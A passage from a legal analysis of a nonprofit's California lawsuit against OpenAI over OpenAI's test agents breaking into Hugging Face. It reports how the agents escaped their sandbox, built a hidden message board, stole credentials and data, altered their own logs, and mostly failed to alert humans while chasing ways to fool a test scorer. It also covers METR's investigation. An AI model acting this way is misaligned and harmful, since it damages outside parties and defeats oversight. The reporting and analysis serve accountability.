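# The lawsuit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack

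## What was filed and what the case asks

On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in San Francisco Superior Court, a California state trial court. The suit concerns a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. LASST argues that the break-in violated California's anti-hacking law and that OpenAI is responsible for it. It asks the court to forbid further break-ins and to award attorneys' fees, but not damages. According to CNBC, this appears to be the first public case that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

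In a short public reply, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the Hugging Face hack "a serious incident", said the company had taken a series of actions in response, and described the lawsuit as "completely without merit" (Ordonez and Zahn, 2026, *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). He gave no legal argument for why LASST should lose, so OpenAI's likely defenses have to be worked out from the statutes and earlier cases.

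### The event behind the suit

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. It is a prominent supporter of open-source AI. Open-source developers make key components available for anyone to examine, modify and build on (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI mostly keeps its models closed.

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as commands and network requests, to act on computers over many steps without a person directing each one. A cyber evaluation tests how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The one in this case used a set of tasks called ExploitGym. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the agent worked out that Hugging Face might hold the reference solutions to the test and broke in to cheat. LASST says about 700 agents joined the attack.

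The case is legally difficult because, in this account, no person decided to hack Hugging Face. Liability under anti-hacking laws depends on what a person or company knowingly did, and OpenAI can say that it set up a test and the agents carried out the hack.

LASST gives its version of events in its complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit and sets out the plaintiff's allegations. No court has yet made findings on any of them. Much of the account is still well supported, because LASST drew it from OpenAI's own technical report, which the company will find awkward to dispute, and an independent report by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Both came out on August 26, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) traces several of the allegations to those two reports.

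The allegations about OpenAI's state of mind are easier to contest, because OpenAI could accept every date and technical detail in its own report and still deny them. LASST claims that OpenAI employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (quoted in Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact that one believes is probably true, and courts can treat it as knowledge.

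### The parties

LASST is the only plaintiff and represents itself alongside the law firm Gerstein Harrow. Hugging Face, whose servers the agents entered, is not a party.

The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI Group PBC is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The OpenAI Foundation, formerly OpenAI, Inc., is the nonprofit that controls it. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint in a separate case in the same court, also names OpenAI OpCo, LLC, OpenAI Holdings, LLC and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Naming fewer defendants could cause LASST trouble if another company in the group employed the people who ran the cyber evaluation, but probably not much, since California courts readily let plaintiffs add defendants as a case goes on.

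### The Unfair Competition Law

LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Despite the law's name, a plaintiff does not have to compete with the defendant or show any effect on competition. Each of the three adjectives is a separate ground for a claim, called a prong. LASST relies on the unlawful prong, which covers practices that break some other law, and the unfair prong, which covers practices that are unfair in themselves.

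The UCL's unlawful prong lets a plaintiff base a claim on a violation of almost any other law, including a criminal statute that the plaintiff could not sue under directly. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), for example, the California Supreme Court let a private corporation use the UCL against a grocery chain over cigarette sales to minors. The Penal Code made those sales a crime but gave the corporation no right to sue.

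At that time practically anyone could bring such a case. Under Proposition 64, which California voters passed in 2004, a private plaintiff has standing only if it suffered an actual injury and lost money or property because of the practice. The Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can sue for the public without meeting that condition.

Under the UCL, a private plaintiff can obtain an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) and restitution (the return of money or property that the defendant took), but not damages. Public prosecutors can also seek civil penalties. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, did so when he brought his own UCL claim against OpenAI in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

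The statute does not offer damages, and OpenAI took nothing from LASST that it could give back, so the remaining remedy is an injunction. The lack of a damages claim is therefore little indication of how serious LASST thinks the harm was. Attorneys' fees are available under a separate California provision, which lets courts award them to a winning party whose case enforced an important right affecting the public interest.

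### The anti-hacking law

The main law that LASST borrows is the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), section 502 of the California Penal Code. LASST alleges three of the offenses it lists, claiming that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to access them, took or used data from those systems, and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for viruses and similar code. The wording about causing access is important because it extends the offense to someone who did not personally carry out the intrusion. The requirement that OpenAI acted "knowingly" is equally important, but it helps OpenAI.

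The CDAFA is a criminal statute, but it also allows civil suits by owners or lessees of the affected computers or data who have suffered damage or loss. Hugging Face seems to qualify easily, but LASST does not, so it has to sue under the UCL.

### How the claims fit together

LASST argues that OpenAI violated the anti-hacking law in the course of its business, which makes the violation an unlawful business practice. It also argues that a plaintiff that lost money or property because of such a practice may ask a court to stop it, and that LASST qualifies because it diverted staff time and money to deal with the hack.

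For the argument to succeed, LASST has to get past a number of questions:

1. Does LASST have standing? Its claimed loss consists of resources it chose to spend on explaining the hack to regulators, civil society and the public.
2. Did the intrusion violate the CDAFA, given that AI agents carried it out?
3. Can OpenAI answer that the AI acted on its own? LASST cites AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026 that bars this defense.
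4. Did OpenAI know enough? Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* puts this allegation in its headline.
5. Was the way OpenAI ran its tests an unfair business practice, whether or not it broke the anti-hacking law?
6. Is another intrusion likely enough to justify a court order?
7. Can a court write an order that OpenAI is able to follow and a judge is able to enforce?

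If LASST lacks standing, the whole case ends, however strong the rest of it is. The questions about the CDAFA, the AI's autonomy and OpenAI's knowledge mainly concern the unlawful prong. If LASST loses on that prong, it can still rely on the unfair prong, though the standard there is much vaguer. Under either prong, it must also persuade the judge that an injunction is needed. An injunction is the only substantive remedy it can get, so winning on the law without one would achieve little in practice.

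LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios that he hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI. A court would decide only whether the two defendants must stop a particular practice.

### Where the case stands

Press coverage up to December 5, 2026 contains no mention of a ruling, a hearing, an amended complaint, the name of a judge or any court filing by OpenAI. Routine filings often go unreported, so the court's docket may well list more.

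Two months with no apparent activity would be normal. California's rules give a plaintiff 60 days to serve a complaint (formally deliver it to the defendants), and the defendants then have 30 days to respond. If LASST used all 60 days, OpenAI's first response would not be due until around the end of December, and extensions are common.

That response could well be a demurrer, a request to throw out the claim because it fails in law even if every alleged fact is true. Standing is the obvious target, since the facts about LASST's spending are simple and the dispute is over whether such spending counts as lost money or property. OpenAI could also use a demurrer to argue that a company does not "knowingly" access a computer when its agents do so without being asked to. A demurrer cannot settle what OpenAI's staff knew in July, because that is a question of evidence. If the case survives that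 stage, LASST can press for internal records about what they knew.

OpenAI might prefer a federal court but would have trouble moving the case there. The reported claims all rest on California law. Federal courts can hear some state-law disputes between parties from different states, and LASST is based in New York, but a defendant generally cannot move a case on that basis when it is sued in its home state. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

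Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the same hack on November 16, in the same court, and he too wants a judge to order the company to change its practices, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Pusateri replied to him more fully than to LASST. He objected that the state was singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and said that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards, and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. Defendants often cite steps like these to argue that a court order is unnecessary, and OpenAI could make the same argument against LASST.

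No report links the two cases formally. California's court rules require parties to give notice when they know of a related case, and the court can then assign both to one judge. That could hurt LASST, since a judge who is also hearing the state's broader case may see less need for a separate order requested by a nonprofit. A ruling that LASST lacks standing would not end the dispute over OpenAI's testing, because Bonta does not have to show that he lost anything to sue.

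## What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face

The break-in happened in July, but LASST's complaint begins its account in May, when agents on OpenAI's research computers first found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Most of that account comes from OpenAI's technical report.

### May to early July: the message board

OpenAI meant to keep these agents off the open internet, or at least to control what they could reach. The agents still needed ordinary software packages, so OpenAI gave them an internal copy of Artifactory, a program that stores packages and fetches new ones from outside. Many agents shared the same copy, so one agent could find what another had left there.

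On May 12, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not get. It left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the notes became a message board that OpenAI had not intended.

By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet, relying partly on information from the message board. The same day, agents working on something else found six Hugging Face user tokens (which work like passwords) exposed online and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in.

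The complaint presents May, June and July as one escalating sequence. OpenAI's own report says that the agents that built the July message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use. This weakens an objection OpenAI could make, that the May episodes took place in training and had nothing to do with its cyber evaluations. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking out of a task's limits, and that agents probed their surroundings in this way more often as one training run went on.

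The first serious takeover came on June 26, when agents working on ExploitGym tasks in a cyber evaluation gave themselves administrator control of Artifactory and created administrator accounts there. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity the next day, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents then used Artifactory so heavily that it went down late on July 4. OpenAI took the compromised copy offline on July 5, replaced it, and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

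### July 8 to 13: the break-in

Agents were back on the internet within minutes of midnight on July 8 (all times are UTC), and they had a new message board by the afternoon. On July 9 they took over a test application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal Labs was running without a login. This gave them a base outside OpenAI's network.

On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face user credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14, while METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mentions two. The credentials belonged to ordinary users, so they did not give access to Hugging Face's internal systems.

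Early on the morning of July 11, one of OpenAI's agents uploaded a malicious dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to disclose confidential information, including credentials for its production systems (the computers that run the live service). At about 16:00 that day, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time.

By early July 12, agents had reached several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together. OpenAI wrote in its report that this took less than 13 hours from the first foothold, and LASST quotes that line in its complaint. OpenAI seems to be counting from the first commands at 16:00. The escalation took about a day if counted from the first leak of confidential information.

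The agents' level of control varied by cluster. OpenAI says their access to one cluster was equivalent to an administrator's, but read-only when they listed its contents. In another, they started their own program with deep access to the machine it ran on. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supports this general picture. Published before anyone had publicly identified the attacker, it describes a spread into several internal clusters over a weekend.

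At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR could not find out why. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

Accounts of how long the attack lasted differ because they measure different things. Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier quotes at length, covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day, with the most actions, 7,677, on July 11. The earliest actions were part of the agents' escape from OpenAI and their preparations elsewhere. Hugging Face puts the time spent inside its own infrastructure at roughly two and a half days, in a passage that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

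### What the agents took and changed

OpenAI admits that its agents ran code on 41 of the Hugging Face servers that process datasets, gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, databases and staff messaging platform, along with dozens of keys to outside services. They did not use everything they collected, but they used the private network credentials to reach source code that Hugging Face's network protections would otherwise have blocked.

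Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed the content of only five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar test. The only customer records the agents read were operational data about search queries.

Agents copied a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account and then downloaded it into OpenAI's own research environment, which could matter to LASST's claim that OpenAI took or used data from Hugging Face. In other cases, agents moved private material into public datasets. One encrypted a private test archive and uploaded it in pieces, and another copied rows from a private dataset.

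The agents also altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and submitted a draft change to its software, which was never released. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and it checked that its published software was clean.

Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. LASST bore none of those costs.

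### How the break-in came to light

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and published a notice about it on July 16. It wrote that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish, but that it did not know which model was behind it. It had also reported the incident to law enforcement agencies, which it did not name. That report did not accuse OpenAI, because the attacker was still unknown. It does help LASST show that Hugging Face regarded the access as unauthorized before it had any reason to take a position on OpenAI.

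OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own network, where agents had by then broken into more systems. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and OpenAI warned Hugging Face on July 20. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the same discovery from a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in early August.

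In *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, published on July 21, OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, all running with reduced safeguards. A week later, it added that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never planned to release.

The July 21 post also credits OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. That is generous, because the alert came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and OpenAI's later report says that nothing about the alert pointed to Hugging Face at the time.

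Hugging Face published its detailed timeline on July 27, and Willison (2026) drew attention to it the next day in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Hugging Face built the timeline by combining its platform logs with agent logs recovered from the outside base. It first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the material, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

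Reports from OpenAI and from METR, which worked with another research group, Redwood Research, came out on August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In a blog post that day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepted that its models had acted in ways "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

### How METR investigated

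Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It also gave them a copy of the main message board and let them question nine of its researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

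OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and almost everything METR read dates from July 7 or later. The two organizations agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the security damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. For technical details of the attack on Hugging Face's systems, METR relied on the two companies' timelines. METR is therefore a strong source on how the agents behaved, but it adds little independent support for the list of what they took.

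OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, so METR paraphrased other passages. METR says the report notes any other removal that was important to its conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage AI companies from inviting outside investigators in future affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

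One reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for these terms and called for the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have.

A more practical weakness is that METR had AI agents do most of the reading, because no one could read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers caught some of the agents' mistakes, expect that they missed others, and could not rule out that the model had misled them. METR's counts are best treated as good estimates. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, LASST could ask for the transcripts themselves.

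### How many agents took part

METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and July 13 and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

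The 700 include agents that may have joined only briefly, so not all of them necessarily broke into a Hugging Face server. Among agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

Hugging Face's timeline, by contrast, refers to "an autonomous AI agent". Hugging Face saw actions that came through shared outside infrastructure and looked like a single campaign. The two descriptions are compatible, because the agents were highly organized. Some coordinated the attack and assigned work to others, which often specialized in one part of it. Agents also developed rules for pausing or vetoing risky steps, but they did not always follow these rules.

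### What the agents were after

All the accounts agree that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, but they differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face.

On July 21 OpenAI gave the same explanation as Hugging Face, that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. In its August report OpenAI again described agents looking for solutions online. METR concluded that most of them were instead looking for information about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

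METR had an analysis agent classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. For about 60 of them, the main motive was to learn about the scorer. For about 30, it was to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Many had both interests, and METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail. METR's explanation is still more convincing than Hugging Face's because it rests on what the agents wrote while deciding to join, whereas Hugging Face had to infer their motives mainly from their actions.

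METR also explains why agents would go to such lengths over a test. In each ExploitGym task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and bring back a secret string as proof. According to METR, the test's creators estimate that around 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to look for a way around them.

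Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings without doing the tasks. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the strings, so they did not simply submit them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not turned on any such check, so the agents could have received full marks without accessing Hugging Face's systems.

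OpenAI can use this account to argue that it did not want the break-in. It gained nothing from the stolen files, the cheating spoiled OpenAI's test, and each agent was instructed to use only the intended weakness. LASST can answer that the agents were still pursuing a goal OpenAI had given them, on computers OpenAI ran.

### What the agents wrote about the attack

METR found strong evidence in the samples it examined that agents often recognized that they were doing something unintended. One noted that the user had authorized an attack only on the target server, not on Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task.

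A few agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and took no part. Another avoided using a stolen key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using other stolen credentials. When an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). Such objections rarely changed what the agents did.

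None of them alerted a human. METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

Agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests. Where the agents explained themselves, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and METR found only weak and rare signs that they meant to hide from people. It could not rule out more skillful tampering that it had missed.

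LASST's complaint cites METR for the claim that some agents knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical", as Bot Mutiny reported. Those words are METR's summary, not an agent's. The complaint also cites an OpenAI blog post for an agent's description of the plan as "clearly infrastructure hacking".

The agents' reasoning makes it hard to describe the break-in as an innocent technical error, but it does not show what any person at OpenAI knew. METR's team read the transcripts weeks after the attack. LASST would need either other evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew or a legal argument for treating an agent's reasoning as the company's knowledge.

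### Where LASST goes further than its sources

According to Law360, LASST contends that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards and failed to restrain them. OpenAI has conceded much less, accepting in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

LASST also holds that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as quoted by Lotz. OpenAI says the agents' acts were unintended, a byproduct of models trying to solve the tasks it had set them.

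## The plaintiff, its lawyers and the absence of Hugging Face

Tyler Whitmer founded LASST in 2024 after more than 15 years as a commercial litigator, according to AIWI's *LASST*, a page on a website that helps AI whistleblowers find support. The group's mission is to use the law to make advances in science and technology safer.

A court deciding whether LASST has standing will ask whether the hack disrupted work the group was already doing, so its activities before July 2026 matter. An organization that took up AI safety only to sue would have a weak claim to standing.

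### LASST's earlier work

One of LASST's first projects concerned research on viruses that could cause a pandemic. In a post that appears to date from 2024, LASST described a plan to file amicus briefs, which let outsiders to a case give the court information or arguments. LASST filed the first brief with a New York appeals court in *McKinniss v. EcoHealth Alliance*, a suit by people who had caught COVID-19 or lost relatives to it.

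The plaintiffs relied partly on strict liability, under which anyone who carries out an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting with dynamite, must pay for the harm it causes even if they were careful. The trial judge threw out the claim, reasoning that laboratory accidents are rare, that reasonable care can remove the risk and that virus research is extremely valuable. LASST did not seek to change the result, but it urged the appeals court to leave open whether strict liability can apply to scientific research. It feared that later courts would read the ruling as protecting all such research, however dangerous.

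LASST's reasoning in that brief is similar to its reasoning in the OpenAI suit. Federal rules on the riskiest pathogen research mostly cover government-funded work, so LASST argued that only the threat of liability would restrain reckless private laboratories. The CDAFA, the law it is using against OpenAI, is less favorable because it requires LASST to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for an escape regardless of what its staff knew.

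LASST also runs a legal defense fund for people who raise concerns about the safety of AI systems. AIWI says the fund can pay for lawyers, court costs and technical experts, and that it is open to current and former employees, contractors and other insiders, and to supporters such as journalists. It does not cover living expenses. The fund is better evidence of an existing AI mission than the pathogen project, but AIWI's page is undated, so LASST would need its own records to show when the fund began.

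Whitmer had also challenged OpenAI in 2025, when he helped lead Not For Private Gain, a coalition that urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from removing its business from its nonprofit parent's control. OpenAI dropped that part of its restructuring plan in May, and the restructuring it completed in October left the OpenAI Foundation formally in control. It is hard to say how much the coalition contributed to this result, because others were also pressing OpenAI and the two attorneys general had the real power.

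This history helps LASST show that its interest in OpenAI predates the hack. It also lets OpenAI portray the group as a long-standing opponent looking for a reason to sue. That portrayal would not defeat the claim, since the UCL does not require a plaintiff to be neutral, but it could make a judge examine more closely whether LASST's spending on the hack was a real loss.

Tech Policy Press lists one other LASST lawyer, senior counsel Ben Rashkovich, who used to work in the Technology Enforcement Division of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair business practices, so that experience is relevant to LASST's claim under the unfair prong.

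Neither LASST's post nor AIWI's page names the group's donors. Who they are doesn't directly affect standing, but OpenAI may well ask. During its litigation with Elon Musk in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized its restructuring and demanded information about their funding.

### Gerstein Harrow

Gerstein Harrow's founders, Charlie Gerstein and Jason Harrow, came from public interest law. Gerstein worked at Civil Rights Corps, a nonprofit known for challenging money bail. Harrow was chief counsel of Equal Citizens, an election reform group. In 2020 he argued before the US Supreme Court that presidential electors may vote as they choose, a position the Court unanimously rejected.

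The firm's most relevant experience is in cryptocurrency, where it has tried to hold people responsible for systems that supposedly ran without anyone in charge. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, it represented users of a lending platform who lost money when a hacker fooled a developer with a phishing email and stole about $55 million. The platform's creators had handed control to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), whose token holders vote on how the software works. Gerstein Harrow argued that the token holders were business partners and so shared liability for the platform's poor security. In March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego found the argument plausible enough to let the case continue.

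*Samuels v. Lido DAO* had a similar outcome. The plaintiff had lost money on tokens issued by Lido, a service that pools users' cryptocurrency to earn rewards. In November 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco held that, on the facts alleged, Lido was an organization run by people, not autonomous software, and that several large investment firms could be liable as partners.

Both rulings came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so neither established that anyone was liable. In the cryptocurrency cases, it was also unclear whether there was any legal entity to sue. LASST does not have that problem, because OpenAI is a company with known officers and assets, and it admits that the agents were its own. LASST's difficulty is proving what the company knew, which partnership law does not help with.

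A third case from the same field, *Kent v. PoolTogether*, is more of a warning. The firm's client put roughly $10 into an online savings lottery and then sued under New York's gambling laws. His complaint said he was worried about cryptocurrency's effects on the climate and on consumers. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the client lacked standing. Federal standing rules do not bind California's state courts, but OpenAI will probably make a similar argument against LASST.

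### Why Hugging Face is not suing

Hugging Face would avoid most of this trouble. As the owner of the affected systems, it could sue directly for damages under the CDAFA. It may also have a federal claim. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* argues that the break-in falls under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and counts Hugging Face's repair and investigation costs as the harm that law requires.

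Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, made public demands instead. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, he wanted OpenAI to release the complete traces of the rogue agents so that any researcher could study them, and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's community build cyber defenses.

Delangue explained in an August 2 television interview that traces record what engineers asked the agents to do and what steps the agents then took. He said the traces would help people work out whether a human, the system or the AI had made the mistake (CBS News' *Transcript* (2026)). LASST would want the same records, since the engineers' instructions are some of the best evidence of what OpenAI intended.

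OpenAI had agreed to neither demand by July 27. Forlini (2026) reported that week, in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, that others besides Delangue wanted more information. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI updated its description of the incident but still had not named the four outside services on which its models had broken into accounts. OpenAI later showed transcripts to METR, but this fell well short of what Delangue had asked for because other researchers still could not study them. Press coverage of LASST's suit two months later mentions no agreement on the computing power.

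The Next Web suggested that OpenAI might refuse because full traces would show competitors in detail how its models behave with reduced safeguards, and because a $100 million payment would set a price for an accident that is likely to happen again. Without a lawsuit or an order from a regulator, OpenAI did not have to agree.

Delangue has said little about why he did not use the courts to apply that pressure. *Nem perelné az OpenAI-t a Hugging Face, de kártérítés szeretne*, published on August 1 by the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus.hu, cited an interview he gave to CNN and reported that he would rather avoid a legal fight. It added that Hugging Face did not intend to take legal action "for now". The company has time to reconsider, because the CDAFA allows three years to bring a civil claim.

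Whitmer has hinted at other explanations. According to Bot Mutiny, he told WIRED that LASST went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting, and that there were "structural reasons" for this. He did not specify those reasons in the remarks Bot Mutiny quotes.

One likely reason is Hugging Face's business relationship with OpenAI. Platformer describes Hugging Face as one of OpenAI's partners, and a platform for sharing models depends on good relations with the companies that make them. OpenAI has released open-weight models there. By late July the two companies had spent two weeks praising each other's handling of the incident, which is why The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* called a lawsuit unlikely.

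A lawsuit would also expose Hugging Face's own security to scrutiny. OpenAI's lawyers could demand internal records and question staff about why the attack went so far. Some outside experts have already criticized it. Kyle Ryan of the security startup Pensar called the break-in "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense", since Hugging Face's tools detected an attack but their alert was not strong enough to bring in a person in time. One stolen credential also gave the agents high privileges on several systems.

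Delangue may have had more to gain from a public campaign. He used the incident to argue that defenders need open models, an argument that also supports Hugging Face's business. A damages award several years later would do little for that campaign. The day after he announced his demands, the chipmaker Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of 37 organizations that makes the same argument. Its founding members include Hugging Face but not OpenAI.

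Delangue did, however, tell CBS News that cyberattacks must stay illegal and that the companies creating agents need to be accountable for them, which is close to LASST's position. He also called for requiring companies to disclose cyberattacks by their agents.

Other parts of the interview are more useful to OpenAI. Delangue compared the agents to a dishwasher, which people trust to run unsupervised but which causes problems if someone puts in the wrong product. He attributed the hack to mistakes by engineers. OpenAI could quote this to support its likely defense that it did not act knowingly. However, Delangue was speaking before OpenAI and METR had published their reports, and he had no special knowledge of what OpenAI's staff knew. He also played down the decision to report the hack to law enforcement, describing it as mandatory, and did not answer directly when the interviewer asked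 whether he thought the hack was a crime.

Hugging Face's absence makes LASST's case harder to prove as well as to bring. LASST can subpoena the company for logs and testimony but cannot count on willing witnesses. A judge may also wonder why an outside group should get an order protecting a company that has not asked for one. LASST's best answer is that the order would protect everyone whose computers OpenAI's agents might enter next, including people who cannot afford to sue.

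Other possible plaintiffs include the Modal Labs customer whose application the agents took over and the owners of the outside accounts they used. Their losses seem to have been much smaller. The Next Web reports that the agents only read the contents of two of the four accounts, and used the others to store data and relay traffic. The Modal customer would also have to explain why it had left its application open to the internet.

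### What LASST wants from the case

Whitmer says he wants to stop development practices that let AI agents autonomously harm outsiders. He told Lotz that he also wants the law to trace such harm to "a responsible human" or company, and he told WIRED that enforcing existing laws against AI companies was "extremely important".

LASST may not achieve that second aim even if it wins, because a California trial court's decision does not bind other judges. To create a precedent, LASST would need a published ruling from an appeals court, which could take years. Other AI companies might still change their practices once a judge let such a case proceed, particularly if LASST obtained embarrassing internal documents.

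An obvious objection to the lawsuit is that LASST is using the courts for advocacy, though OpenAI has not publicly made it. LASST campaigns to change how an industry works, and it was not hacked itself. Californians voted for Proposition 64 partly to stop private lawyers from bringing UCL cases for clients who had suffered no injury. The measure also stated that only public officials should sue on behalf of the general public.

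LASST can reply that many people sue on principle, and that standing does not depend on motive. It can add that someone had to act. When LASST filed, Hugging Face had shown no sign of suing and California's attorney general had not yet sued. Attorney General Bonta's suit in November considerably weakens that last argument.

The lawsuit could also set a precedent that hurts later plaintiffs. LASST had a similar worry in its pathogen project, where it filed its brief in *McKinniss* because it feared that a weak case brought by others would produce a ruling that protected dangerous research for years. LASST's standing is in serious doubt, but losing on that ground would do limited damage, since a better-placed plaintiff could still sue. An appeals court ruling that a company does not "knowingly" access a computer when its AI agents break in would do much more damage, because it would also make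 it harder for Hugging Face and any future victim to win.

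## Whether LASST has the right to sue

LASST did not own any of the computers that OpenAI's agents broke into. The loss it claims is staff time. In the complaint, as Bot Mutiny reports it, LASST says its staff spent "dozens of hours" explaining the hack to regulators, civil society and the public, time that would otherwise have gone to other projects. They have given three briefings so far. According to Constantin, LASST says it also diverted money, but no coverage of the suit gives an amount.

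Those hours must count as lost money or property under section 17204 of California's Business and Professions Code. LASST's allegations are modest, but two California Supreme Court decisions on that section, one about door locks and one about a health insurer, make its chances better than they might seem.

### What counts as lost money or property

Proposition 64 amended section 17204 to require that a private plaintiff have suffered "injury in fact" and have lost "money or property" because of the practice it is suing over.

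"Injury in fact" comes from federal constitutional law. It means harm that is concrete, affects the plaintiff personally, and has happened or is about to happen. The words "money or property" narrow this to economic harm, so a plaintiff who is merely offended by a business practice cannot sue.

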